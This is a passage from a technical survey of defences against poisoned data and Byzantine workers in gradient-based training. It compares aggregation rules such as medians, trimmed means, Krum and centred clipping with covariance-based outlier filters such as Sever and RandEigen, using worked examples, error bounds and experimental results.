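Strong convexity ensures that θ is close to the clean solution θ* when the clean gradient is small. Without strong convexity, a robust gradient estimate can still lead training to a point where the clean gradient is small, but that point may be far from θ*.

Suppose the gradient error is at most β everywhere and the step size is 1/L. Then each step satisfies

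new risk ≤ old risk − (‖clean gradient‖² − β²) / (2L)

The risk therefore falls whenever the clean gradient is longer than β. It cannot fall forever, so training eventually reaches a point where the clean gradient's length is about β or less. Beyond that point, the risk is not guaranteed to keep falling.

If the risk is θ⁴/4, for instance, the clean gradient is θ³. With β = 0.1, an attacker can stop training 0.46 away from the minimum. Reducing β a hundredfold only shrinks that distance to 0.1.

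The outcome can be worse with a non-convex loss, where the gradient is also small near peaks and saddle points. The earlier model that predicts θ²x, trained on x = 1, y = 4, has a clean gradient of −0.08 at θ = 0.01. A clean run with a small step size would leave this point and end at θ = 2. With β = 0.1, an attacker can cancel the gradient and keep θ at 0.01. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so in general only the guarantee of a small gradient applies to them.

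Logistic regression is convex, but its curvature approaches zero as the parameters grow. Prasad and colleagues therefore restrict the parameters to a bounded region, and return θ to the nearest point of that region whenever a step leaves it. Linear regression loses strong convexity when the inputs do not vary in some direction. *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation* (Marchis and Loh, 2025) studies this case for heavy-tailed data without an attacker. Its bounds on the distance to θ* include the length of the component of θ* in such directions, however large the sample, because the data contain no information about that component. For general convex losses, Marchis and Loh bound only the excess risk, which is the risk minus its minimum.

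### Newton steps and momentum

Newton's method takes fewer steps than gradient descent because it uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, to adjust each step to the curvature. Ioannou and colleagues replace both the gradient and the Hessian with robust estimates. Once θ is close enough to θ*, the part of their error bound that depends on the starting point falls in proportion to 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and 1/65,536 over four steps. A method that halves the error at each step needs 16 steps for the same reduction. The number of steps to reach the floor grows like log log(1/ε), compared with log(1/ε) for robust gradient descent.

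Each step takes much longer, though, because the Hessian has p² entries and Ioannou and colleagues estimate it as one long vector. The computing time per step therefore grows roughly in proportion to p⁶, compared with p³ for the gradient. With 100 inputs, that is a factor of a million. The proven floor is also p times higher, unless the inputs satisfy a further condition, such as every four of them being independent. In simulations with 10 inputs, 1,000 examples and contamination of 10% to 30%, the Newton version reduced the error in fewer steps. Ioannou and colleagues also propose a version that takes less computing time and needs only robust gradients, but they have not proved that it converges.

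Marchis and Loh instead add Nesterov momentum, which evaluates the gradient slightly ahead of the current θ. In linear regression with Huber contamination, they prove faster convergence to an error floor that again grows like √(ε log p). Their proof requires L/m to be below about 1.77 and ε to be neither too large nor too small.

These conditions leave little room for the accelerated method to improve on ordinary descent. When L/m = 1.5, ordinary robust gradient descent multiplies the distance by at most 0.2 per step if the gradients are exact. The corresponding factor for the accelerated method is about 0.43, so its guarantee is better only when gradient errors have slowed ordinary descent considerably. For this ratio, the theorem applies when α is between about 0.29m and 0.37m, and over that range the factor for ordinary descent rises from 0.43 to 0.50. Marchis and Loh suggest that a different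 proof might relax the conditions.

Momentum helps more when the risk is convex but not strongly convex. Marchis and Loh study this case with unpoisoned data and losses with bounded gradients, adding random noise to the gradients to protect privacy. Apart from the error due to that noise, their bound on the excess risk shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/5) with ordinary gradient descent and n^(−2/5) with momentum, for the same number of steps.

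## Aggregation rules based on medians, trimming, distances and clipping

Most of the simple rules for estimating the clean mean gradient come from research on distributed training, where up to f of the n workers may be Byzantine. A trainer can also apply them to per-example gradients on a single machine.

Suppose five workers report gradients of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.05 and −20 for a model with one parameter. The gradients from the four honest workers have a mean of 1.0125. The mean of all five is −3.19, so ordinary averaging would move the parameter in the wrong direction.

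### Medians and trimmed means of each coordinate

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. For parameter j, the server takes the median of the jth entries of the n gradients, which is 1.0 in the example. If fewer than half the workers are bad, every entry of the result lies between the smallest and largest honest values for that entry, and the server doesn't need to know f. The computation time is proportional to np, where p is the number of parameters, as it is for averaging.

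The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the b largest and b smallest values of each entry and averages the rest:

(1/(n − 2b)) × (sum of the n − 2b remaining values)

With b = 1, the server drops the lowest and highest values, −20 and 1.1, and the average of the other three is about 0.98. The rule tolerates f bad workers only if b is at least f. If a second worker sends −20 in place of 0.9, trimming one value from each end leaves one −20 in the average, which falls to −5.98, while the median stays at 1.0. Sorting raises the amount of computation to np log n.

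Both rules can produce a vector that does not resemble any worker's gradient. If three honest workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each coordinate has one 1 and two 0s. The median and the trimmed mean with b = 1 are both (0, 0, 0), so training stalls even though there is no attacker.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how accurate the two rules are when each of n workers holds k examples from the same distribution and a share ε of the workers is bad. For a strongly convex risk, and leaving out constants, logarithms and the effect of dimension, the final distance from the minimiser is at most

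- ε/√k + 1/√(nk) with the trimmed mean
- ε/√k + 1/√(nk) + 1/k with the median

The term 1/√(nk) is the ordinary sampling error for nk examples. An honest worker's gradient is off by about 1/√k, and the bad workers can shift the result by about ε times that amount. The median's rate has an extra term because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean, although each worker's gradient becomes less skewed as it averages over more examples. Yin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the two terms in the trimmed mean's rate.

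With 100 workers, 10% of them bad, and 10,000 examples each, the shared terms are 0.001 each and the median's extra term is only 0.0001. With 10 examples each, the shared terms are about 0.03 each and the extra term is 0.1, so the trimmed mean is better when workers hold little data. However, its proof assumes that very large gradients are much rarer than the median's proof requires, and the server must know an upper limit on ε.

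The term ε/√k shrinks as workers collect more data, unlike the error floor from poisoned examples in the previous section. It shrinks because Yin and colleagues assume that the honest workers' data are entirely clean. If an attacker poisons 1% of every worker's data, all the reports shift in the same direction, and no rule that uses only the reports can detect the shift.

Yin and colleagues tested the median and the trimmed mean on MNIST, with the images split at random among 40 workers. On 5% of the workers, they replaced each label y with 9 − y, so a 0 became a 9. The accuracy of logistic regression fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with the ordinary mean, but only to 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

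Researchers still apply both rules to new statistical problems. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use them to train a multi-class classifier with many features, only a few of which matter for any class. In each round, a coordinating machine takes the trimmed mean or median of the workers' gradients. It then adds a linear term to the loss on its own data, so that the gradient of the adjusted loss at the current parameters equals this robust estimate. Finally, it minimises the adjusted loss plus a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero.

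For the trimmed mean, Wang and colleagues prove an error bound with the same two terms as Yin and colleagues' rate, multiplied by K^(5/2) and by √(s log(KD)), so the number of features, D, enters only through a logarithm. If ε is about 1/√n, for instance 10% of 100 workers, the bad workers add no more error than sampling does. But the theorem requires the number of examples per worker to exceed a multiple of nK¹²s⁴. With 5 classes and 10 relevant features, K¹²s⁴ alone is about 2.4 trillion. The multiple is unknown, so this is not a literal minimum, but the proof gives little assurance for data sets of ordinary size.

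### Geometric medians

The geometric median is the vector v that minimises the sum of distances to the reported gradients,

‖v − x₁‖ + … + ‖v − xₙ‖

The mean minimises the sum of squared distances to the gradients, so gradients further away pull it harder. The geometric median minimises the sum of unsquared distances, so every gradient pulls it equally hard. In one dimension it is the ordinary median, which is 1.0 in the example. For the three reports whose coordinate-wise median was zero, the geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the same as their mean.

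This rule also tolerates any f below n/2. It has no closed formula, so the server has to approximate it. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives the computation needed to reach accuracy t as proportional to np + p/t².

Chen, Su and Xu (2017) add an averaging step in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*. The server divides the gradients into batches, averages each batch, and takes the geometric median of the averages. In the running example, the batches (1.0, 1.1), (0.9, 1.05) and (−20) have means of 1.05, 0.975 and −20, so the result is 0.975. Averaging reduces the noise in the honest gradients, but a single bad gradient corrupts its batch's mean, so the server needs at least 2f + 1 batches for most of them to be clean.

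With N examples in total, Chen and colleagues prove an error proportional to

√(p(2f + 1)/N)

after a number of rounds that grows like log N. For 100 parameters and a million examples, this is 0.01 without attackers and 0.03 with four bad workers, apart from constants. The guarantee holds even if different workers are bad in each round. For a fixed number of workers and examples, however, the error grows roughly like √ε once there are several bad workers, whereas Yin and colleagues' rates grow like ε.

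### Krum and MultiKrum

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one of the reported gradients. It gives each gradient xᵢ the score

s(i) = sum of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 gradients closest to xᵢ

and returns the gradient with the lowest score. In the example, with f = 1, each score uses the two nearest neighbours. The value 1.05 has a score of 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.005. The scores of 1.0 and 1.1 are 0.0125, that of 0.9 is 0.0325, and that of −20 is about 878, so Krum picks 1.05.

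Two attackers could together defeat a simpler rule that chooses the gradient with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Suppose a fifth honest worker reports 0.95, one attacker reports −1,000 and the other reports −165.83, which is the mean of all seven values. The mean always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server would choose −165.83. Krum ignores the most distant gradients and picks an honest value.

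Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum works when 2f + 2 is less than n and the honest gradients are accurate enough. With 20 workers, 4 of them bad, the clean gradient must be at least about 9.5 times as long as the typical error of an honest worker's gradient. Workers can reduce that error by averaging over larger batches, but the clean gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum, so the condition eventually fails. Krum also uses only one worker's gradient, so it loses the main benefit of having many workers, which is that averaging their gradients reduces noise. Its running time is proportional to n²(p + log n). With 100 workers and a billion parameters, comparing every pair takes on the order of 10¹³ operations, about a hundred times as many as averaging.

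MultiKrum averages the q gradients with the lowest scores. In the example, q = 4 gives 1.0125, exactly the honest mean. Later theoretical work on both rules mostly uses a slightly different score, based on the n − f nearest gradients including xᵢ itself. With that score, the rules tolerate any f below n/2, and Krum picks 1.0 instead of 1.05 in the example.

### Clipping around a reference vector

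Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proposed centred clipping. The server starts with a guess v at the honest mean, such as the aggregate from the previous round. It shortens any gradient's difference from v that is longer than a limit c, and then averages:

v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v) × min(1, c/‖xᵢ − v‖)

With v = 0.8 and c = 0.5, clipping leaves the four honest differences unchanged and shrinks the difference for −20 from −20.8 to −0.5. The result is 0.87. Repeating the step with each result as the new v converges to 0.8875, which is further from the honest mean than the median or trimmed mean in this example. Each pass takes about as much computation as ordinary averaging.

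The result of a single pass stays within c of v however many workers are bad, but its accuracy depends on choosing v and c well. Starting from v = 0, the first pass also clips the honest gradients and gives only 0.3, and the next two give 0.6 and 0.83. With v = 0.8 and c = 20, the outlier is barely clipped and the result is −3.03. If the server repeats the passes until the result settles, a majority of bad workers can move it anywhere.

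### When honest gradients look like outliers

Median-based rules and Krum can fail without any attacker, because the middle of a distribution is not always its mean. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of an odd number of workers who each report 1 or −1 with equal probability. With many workers the mean is close to 0, but the median and Krum still return 1 or −1. They also consider a skewed distribution with density 3/x⁴ for x above 1. Its mean is 1.5, but its median is about 1.26. Trimming 10% from each end gives about 1.34, so the trimmed mean is also biased, but less than the median.

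A similar problem occurs when some classes are much more common than others. Gradients from images of the same class tend to be close together, so these rules favour the most common classes and ignore the rest. If the data are randomly distributed among workers, larger batches reduce the problem because each worker's gradient then covers more classes, but they do not help when each worker holds different classes.

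Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) tested this in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, using an imbalanced version of MNIST and 20 honest workers. When the workers' data were alike, every rule reached at least 97.7% accuracy. When the data differed, the ordinary mean and centred clipping reached 98.8%, but Krum fell to 89.9%, the geometric median to 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median to 80.4%. Clipping does well here because it keeps the full contribution of every gradient close enough to v, instead of picking out a central one.

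### A common measure of robustness

The guarantees above rest on different assumptions, which makes them hard to compare. Allouah and colleagues therefore introduced a common measure called (f, κ)-robustness. The letter κ already stands for the contraction factor of robust gradient descent, so ρ replaces it below. A rule F has robustness coefficient ρ if, for any n vectors and any subset S of n − f of them,

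‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − mean of S‖² ≤ ρ × (variance of S)

The variance of S is the average squared distance of its vectors from their mean. The condition has to hold for every S because the identities of the honest workers are unknown.

In the running example, the honest variance is about 0.0055. The ratio of each rule's squared error to this variance is 0.03 for the median, 0.16 for the trimmed mean, 0.26 for Krum and about 3,200 for the ordinary mean. The coefficient ρ is the largest value this ratio can take for any input.

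No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f). Suppose five workers, with f = 1, report 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The rule must return 0, because the four 0s may be the honest reports and their variance is zero. But the honest reports may be the 1 and three of the 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875. The squared error is then 0.0625, a third of the variance, so the coefficient must be at least 1/3, which equals f/(n − 2f).

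*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) defines each rule's optimal coefficient as the smallest ρ that satisfies the inequality. The values that Allouah and colleagues derived earlier are upper bounds on this coefficient. The table combines the upper bounds from both papers, using the later and slightly lower one for Krum.

| Rule | Upper bound on ρ | 4 bad of 17 | 1 bad of 100 |
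|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 8.3 | 4.1 |
| Trimmed mean, b = f | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 3.9 | 0.06 |
| Krum | 5.83(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| MultiKrum, q = n − f | see below | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Lowest possible for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.44 | 0.01 |

Only the trimmed mean's bound approaches zero as the share of bad workers falls. The bounds for the medians and Krum cannot, because a single attacker can determine the result when the honest workers are evenly split. If 50 honest workers report 1, 50 report −1 and one attacker reports 1, the median is 1. That is a distance of 1 from the honest mean of 0, and the honest variance is also 1, so ρ must be at least 1.

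The coefficient ρ affects where training ends. Let G² be the largest variance of the honest workers' gradients at any θ. Allouah and colleagues prove that robust gradient descent with a suitable step size finds a model where the squared length of the honest mean gradient is at most 4ρG² plus a term proportional to 1/T, where T is the number of steps. With G = 0.1 and one bad worker in a hundred, the bound on the gradient's length after many steps is about 0.05 for the trimmed mean and 0.40 for the median. The proof assumes a smooth loss but not a convex one, so it covers some neural networks, though a small gradient does not guarantee a good model.

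For MultiKrum, Bareilles and colleagues prove the upper bound

ρ ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f) × (√((n − 2f)/q) + √(2f/q) + f/q)²

and show that it never needs to exceed their bound for Krum. When f is small compared with n, the bound starts to improve on Krum's once q exceeds about 17% of n, and it is lowest at q = n − f. They also prove that MultiKrum's coefficient at q = n − f is at least 4f/(n − 2f) when fewer than a third of the workers are bad.

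With one bad worker in a hundred, Krum's coefficient is at least 0.98, while MultiKrum's is between 0.04 and 1.33. The result gives MultiKrum a better guarantee than Krum, but does not settle whether it is as good as the trimmed mean. This is consistent with the preference for MultiKrum over Krum that Bareilles and colleagues report among practitioners. They describe their result as the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, but *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already proved a bound for a slightly modified MultiKrum under a different criterion, called resilient averaging.

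A coefficient that does not depend on p can still allow a large error in high dimensions, because the variance in the definition is a sum over all coordinates. If the standard deviation is at most σ in every direction, the error of the coordinate-wise rules can grow like σ√(εp), according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022).

### Reducing the honest variance first

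The bound on the squared error is ρ times the honest variance, so a defender can also reduce the error by making the honest gradients more alike before aggregating them.

#### Worker momentum

With worker momentum, each worker sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

new average = γ × old average + (1 − γ) × new gradient

If θ changes slowly and the noise is independent between rounds, γ = 0.9 divides the variance of this noise by 19. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker shifts each of its reports by 1. In any one round, the shift looks like ordinary noise. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of the honest reports to about 0.23 but leaves the shift at 1, so the attacker's report then lies more than four standard deviations from the honest mean.

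*Learning from History*, by Karimireddy and colleagues, proves that rules without memory cannot avoid this problem. If a rule would give the same result after the workers swapped identities between rounds, an attacker can keep the final loss above its minimum by an amount proportional to εσ²/m, where σ² is the variance of an honest gradient and m is the strong convexity constant. This covers medians, trimmed means and Krum when workers send only their latest gradients. The paper also proves that combining momentum with a robust aggregation rule overcomes the problem if the workers' data come from the same distribution and the same workers are bad throughout. An attacker who could take over different workers each round would leave no consistent history to detect. Momentum does not remove lasting differences between honest workers' data, because averaging over time preserves them along with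 the attacker's shift.

#### Bucketing

Bucketing reduces those differences by having the server shuffle the gradients, divide them into groups of s, and pass the group averages to the aggregation rule. Suppose that, of 21 honest workers, 11 report 1 and 10 report −1. The median is 1, although the mean is only about 0.05. With random groups of three, the median of the seven averages is always 1/3 or −1/3, because a median of 1 or −1 would need four groups of identical values, and so 12 workers reporting the same value.

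In the bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues show that averaging gradients in groups of s before aggregation reduces the variance between honest inputs by a factor of s, but can raise the share of bad inputs by the same factor. If 10% of the workers are bad, groups of four can leave 40% of the averages contaminated. The geometric median still tolerates this share, but groups of five could raise it to 50%, which the median does not tolerate. The proof for Krum requires the contaminated share to stay below a quarter, which limits the groups to two workers each.

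#### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Bucketing depends on a random shuffle, and an unlucky one can spread the bad gradients over many groups. Allouah and colleagues instead replace every gradient with the average of its n − f nearest gradients, including itself. In the running example, each honest value becomes 1.0125 and −20 becomes about −4.26. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum then all return 1.0125, the mean of the honest gradients. A malicious gradient that lies among the honest ones would enter their averages too, so this step would not remove its influence completely. It takes time proportional to n²p, similar to Krum.

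Mixing changes a rule's coefficient from ρ to at most

(8f/(n − f)) × (ρ + 1)

With mixing, the bound approaches zero as the share of bad workers does, even for the medians and Krum. With one bad worker in a hundred, mixing lowers the bound for the coordinate-wise median from 4.1 to 0.41. When more than about 9% of the workers are bad, however, mixing raises the bound. Mixing never improves the proven bound for the trimmed mean.

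In experiments, mixing helped even when the share of attackers was much higher than this theory covers. Allouah and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST with 17 workers, 4 of them attackers, and the honest workers held very different data from one another. Every method used momentum and faced five attacks, and the table gives its accuracy under the most damaging one. Without attackers, ordinary averaging reached 98.0%.

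| Rule | Momentum only | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

These are the highest accuracies at any point in training, averaged over five runs, so the final models may have been worse. Bucketing helped three of the rules but hurt the geometric median. Mixing helped all four, but the best result was still 19 points below the accuracy without attackers.

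One of the five attacks flipped labels, which requires only poisoned data. It reduced accuracy to 12.8% with Krum, 33.3% with the coordinate-wise median and 36.9% with the trimmed mean, while the geometric median reached 93.9%. With mixing, all four rules reached at least 93%. In Yin and colleagues' test with altered labels, the median and trimmed mean lost only about a point, but 5% of the workers were bad instead of 24%, and the honest workers' data were alike.

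## Filters that find outliers through the covariance of the gradients

Coordinate-wise rules such as the median allow a small error in every parameter, and in a large model these errors add up. Suppose that clean gradients have 10,000 independent entries, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and that 10% of all gradients are poisoned. If every poisoned gradient exceeds the clean mean by 1 in each entry, the median of each entry is off by about 0.14. The whole vector is off by 0.14 × √10,000, or 14 standard deviations, compared with 10 for the ordinary mean.

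In general, with p parameters, the coordinate-wise median can be off by about ε√p. Diakonikolas and Kane note that the same is true of the geometric median if the outliers all lie in the same direction from the mean. The best possible error does not grow with p. It is about √ε if the trainer knows only that the clean gradients have a standard deviation of at most 1 in every direction. At ε = 0.1 and p = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the best possible error is about 0.3, compared with 10 for the medians.

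Checking gradients one at a time does not solve the problem. A clean gradient in this example has a length of about 100, because its 10,000 entries each contribute about 1 to the squared length. The poisoned gradients are about as long, so none of them looks unusual on its own.

The trainer could instead look at the gradients along one direction at a time, where the ordinary median works well, and combine the results across all directions. Tukey's median, which is based on this idea, has an error of only about ε for normal data, but computing it is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known or expected. Filters based on the covariance matrix, which gives the variance of the gradients in every direction, avoid most of this work by examining only the directions with unusually high variance.

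### Why a harmful shift raises the variance

Take a single direction, along which the clean gradients have mean 0 and variance 1. If an attacker places a share ε of the gradients at a distance D, the overall mean moves to εD. To shift the mean by δ, the attacker therefore needs D = δ/ε. The variance of the mixed gradients is then

(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)δ²/ε

The first term is the spread of the clean gradients, and the second comes from the gap between the clean and poisoned groups. Spreading the poisoned gradients around D would only raise the variance further.

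At ε = 0.1, shifting the mean by 1 requires poisoned gradients at a distance of 10. These add 9 to the variance, for a total of 9.9, which is easy to notice. Shifting the mean by 0.1 requires a distance of only 1 and adds 0.09, for a total of 0.99. This is slightly less than the clean variance, so the trainer cannot detect the attack, but the shift is only a tenth of a standard deviation.

In the example with 10,000 parameters, the poisoned gradients shift the mean by 10 along one direction and add 900 to the variance in that direction. A clean gradient is as long as a poisoned one, but its length is spread over all directions, so its component along any one of them is only about 1.

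The formula also gives a limit on the damage that can remain undetected. If ε = 0.1 and no direction has a variance above 2, then 9δ² is at most 1.1, so the mean is off by at most 0.35, regardless of the number of parameters. If the clean standard deviation is at most σ in every direction, the limit is proportional to σ√ε.

### The filter

A spectral filter uses this fact to remove outliers in rounds:

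1. Subtract the mean from every gradient.
2. Find the direction v in which the gradients have the largest variance. This is the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix.
3. If the variance along v is acceptable, return the mean of the remaining gradients.
4. Otherwise, score each gradient by the square of its component along v, remove or down-weight those with the highest scores, and go back to step 1.

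*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) chooses a random cut-off between zero and the highest score and removes every gradient that scores at or above it. A gradient's chance of removal is therefore proportional to its score.

Suppose 90 clean gradients have mean 0 and variance 1 along v, and ten poisoned gradients lie at 10. The overall mean is 1, so each poisoned gradient scores 81, while the clean ones score 2 on average. The filter removes all ten poisoned gradients and, on average, about two clean ones.

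If the ten poisoned gradients lay at 1 instead, they would score only 0.81 each, and the filter would remove mostly clean gradients. Step 3 prevents this by stopping the filter once the variance is acceptable. Losing a few clean gradients does little harm, because removing a share ε of them shifts the mean by at most about σ√ε, which is similar to the error the filter has to allow anyway.

An attacker can also divide the outliers among several perpendicular directions. The filter therefore has to find v again after each removal.

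### Splitting the space instead of removing points

Robust gradient descent, as Prasad and colleagues implement it, uses a related method by Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala. After discarding the most extreme gradients, the method splits the p-dimensional space into the p/2 directions in which the gradients vary most and the p/2 in which they vary least. It takes the ordinary mean in the low-variance half and repeats the procedure on the high-variance half until one dimension is left, where it discards extreme values and averages the rest. Finally, it combines the estimates from all the rounds into one vector.

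The ordinary mean is safe to use in the low-variance half because outliers can greatly raise the variance in only a few directions. In the example with 10,000 parameters, suppose the first step discards every gradient much longer than 100. The remaining outliers, 10% of the data, can add at most about 0.1 × 100² = 1,000 to the total variance across all directions. In the half of the directions with the least variance, they can add at most 0.2 to the variance in any one direction. By the formula above, 9δ² is at most 0.2, so the mean in that half is off by at most 0.15.

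Reducing 10,000 dimensions to one takes 14 halvings. If each round had an error of 0.15, the total error would be about 0.56, because the squares of errors in perpendicular directions add. The number of rounds grows like log p, which explains the factor √(log p) in Prasad and colleagues' error bounds. This factor grows much more slowly than √p, but a filter that removes points can avoid it.

### Sever: filtering after training

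Running a filter at every step of gradient descent takes a lot of computation, and Diakonikolas and colleagues found that most of these runs removed nothing. Sever therefore trains the model until the mean gradient is close to zero, then computes the gradient of every example at that point and applies one round of the filter. If the filter removes any examples, Sever retrains the model on the rest and repeats the process.

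Training stops where the clean and poisoned gradients cancel, by the balance condition. If the clean mean gradient is still large there, the poisoned gradients must be much larger in the opposite direction, which raises the variance. In the earlier linear regression with θ* = 2, poisoning 1% of the data made training stop at −1. The clean mean gradient there is −3 and each poisoned gradient is 297, so the gap between the groups adds 891 to the variance. After Sever removes the poisoned examples, retraining ends at 2.

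Correctly labelled outliers have zero gradients at the clean solution, so Sever does not remove them, and they can still make the initial training diverge.

#### What Sever guarantees

Suppose the clean gradients have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, at every parameter setting the model may reach. Suppose also that there are enough clean examples for their mean gradient to be within σ√ε of the population mean. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 9/10, Sever then finds a point where the gradient of the clean risk has norm at most a constant times σ√ε, plus the tolerance of the training method. The bound does not depend on p, and it also holds for non-convex losses.

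If the clean risk is strongly convex with constant m, the distance from the clean solution is at most proportional to σ√ε/m. This bound has the same form as the error floor of robust gradient descent. For a non-convex loss, the result guarantees only a small gradient, which has the limitations described earlier.

The more specific theorems can require very large samples. For linear regression, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove an error proportional to √ε using a number of examples proportional to p⁵/ε². With 100 inputs and ε = 0.1, that is 10¹² examples, up to a constant factor. Logistic regression and support vector machines need only about p/ε examples, but the excess loss may be as large as a constant times ε^(1/4), and ε^(1/4) is 0.32 when ε = 1%.

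#### Experiments on regression

In their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler version of Sever that removes a fixed share of the highest-scoring examples in each round, for a fixed number of rounds. They compared it with filters that score examples by the input's distance from the mean, the loss, the gradient's length or the gradient's distance from the mean gradient. Every filter used the same cycle of training, removal and retraining, so the comparison isolates the effect of looking for a shared direction.

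One task was to predict protein activity using a drug-discovery data set with 410 features and 3,084 training examples. The attack was designed to make ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large parameters, predict zero for every input. Every poisoned example had nearly the same input, chosen so that the clean and poisoned gradients cancelled when all parameters were zero. Diakonikolas and colleagues then adjusted the sizes of the inputs and outputs until the other filters failed to separate the poison from the clean data.

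With ten poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, Sever had a mean squared error of 1.42. The alternatives, including no filtering, had errors between 1.51 and 2.33, and the error without poison was 1.23. Most of the other filters did worse than no defence because they removed mainly clean examples, which increased the share of poison. But Sever's advantage over the best alternative was fairly small, and the attack had been designed to defeat those alternatives. When Diakonikolas and colleagues tuned the attack against Sever instead, the error remained relatively small.

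#### Experiments on spam

The second task was to classify the Enron emails, which had proved easy to poison in the experiments by Suya and colleagues. Diakonikolas and colleagues trained a support vector machine on 4,137 emails with 5,116 features, and tried 96 settings of a strong poisoning attack. With one poisoned email per 100 clean ones, Sever's highest error rate was 7.3%, while the highest rates for the alternatives ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%. The error rate without poison was 3%. The theory does not cover this experiment, because there were fewer emails than features.

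At three poisoned emails per 100, Sever's highest error rate rose to 13.5%. Its error stayed below 7% in 42 of the 48 attacks that Diakonikolas and colleagues examined. In the other six, its error was much higher, and the first model classified some of the poisoned emails correctly. With the hinge loss, an example that the model classifies correctly by a wide enough margin has a gradient of zero, so these emails received low scores. After Sever removed other poisoned emails, the retrained model misclassified the low-scoring ones, and their scores rose sharply.

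The experiment had allowed only two rounds of removal. With a third round, the error was at most 7.4% in all six cases. But Diakonikolas and colleagues added the third round after seeing these attacks, so the result does not show that three rounds are enough against other attacks. The version of Sever in the theorem has no limit on the number of rounds and continues until the variance is acceptable.

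### Filtering workers instead of examples

*Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning* (Su and Xu, 2019) applies a filter to the gradients that workers report in each round of distributed training. The filter approximates each report by a weighted average of the reports and looks for directions in which large differences remain. It reduces the weight of the workers with large differences, and drops a worker once its weight falls to half or less. When the differences are small enough, the server averages the remaining workers' reports.

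Suppose that f of n workers are bad and that N examples are divided equally among the workers. Each honest report averages N/n examples, so its standard deviation is about √(n/N) in any direction. The filter's error is about √ε times that, and since ε = f/n, the result is √(f/N). Adding the ordinary sampling error gives a total error proportional to

√(f/N) + √(p/N)

Ignoring constants, this bound is 0.02 with 100 parameters, a million examples and 100 bad workers, while the bound Chen and colleagues proved for the geometric median of batch averages is 0.14. As long as f is not much larger than p, the bad workers barely increase the error beyond what sampling alone would cause.

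Su and Xu's proof requires a strongly convex risk and allows at most a quarter of the workers to be bad, though which workers are bad can change between rounds. It also requires the number of examples, N, to exceed a constant times p² log⁸(Np), where p is the number of parameters. With 100 parameters and a million examples, p² log⁸(Np) is above 10¹⁴, so the theorem shows how the error scales but does not apply to a data set of this size.

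Su and Xu's theorem allows the same data in every round, while Prasad and colleagues' theorem uses fresh data at each step. Su and Xu therefore have to prove that their gradient estimate is accurate at all allowed values of θ at once. They criticise Prasad and colleagues for proving accuracy only at one value at a time, but this is enough when the data are fresh. Su and Xu also object that Sever's sample-size proof assumes bounded gradients and needs very large samples when that bound grows with the number of parameters, as it does in linear regression.

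### A cheaper spectral step

The covariance matrix of p-dimensional gradients has p² entries, or 10¹⁸ for a model with a billion parameters. Some implementations therefore divide each gradient into chunks of about 1,000 entries and filter each chunk separately. The errors from the chunks add up, so the total error can again grow with the size of the model.

In *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) propose RandEigen, which shortens the gradients instead. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which reduces its p entries to about 100 × log p, or about 1,250 for a model with 262,000 parameters. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, this projection is likely to preserve the distances between gradients to within about 10%, so a group of outliers that stood out before usually still does.

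RandEigen then uses power iteration to find the direction in which the shortened gradients vary most. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the covariance matrix, which turns the vector towards the top eigenvector. RandEigen removes gradients at random, each with a probability proportional to its distance from the mean along that direction, and always removes the furthest one. Finally, it averages the full-length versions of the gradients that remain.

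The original filter stops when the largest variance falls below a threshold based on the variance of clean gradients, which the trainer may not know. RandEigen stops when the largest variance barely changes between rounds. It also stops after 2εn rounds, or when fewer than (1 − 5ε)n gradients remain.

For n gradients, the running time is proportional to np, apart from logarithmic factors. In tests by Lee and colleagues, RandEigen was about 15 times as fast as an earlier filter on 1,000 entries and more than 300 times as fast on about 9,000. With 100 workers and an image classifier of about 262,000 parameters, RandEigen took 2.5 seconds per step to combine the gradients, the chunked filter took 38 seconds, and plain averaging took less than a hundredth of a second.

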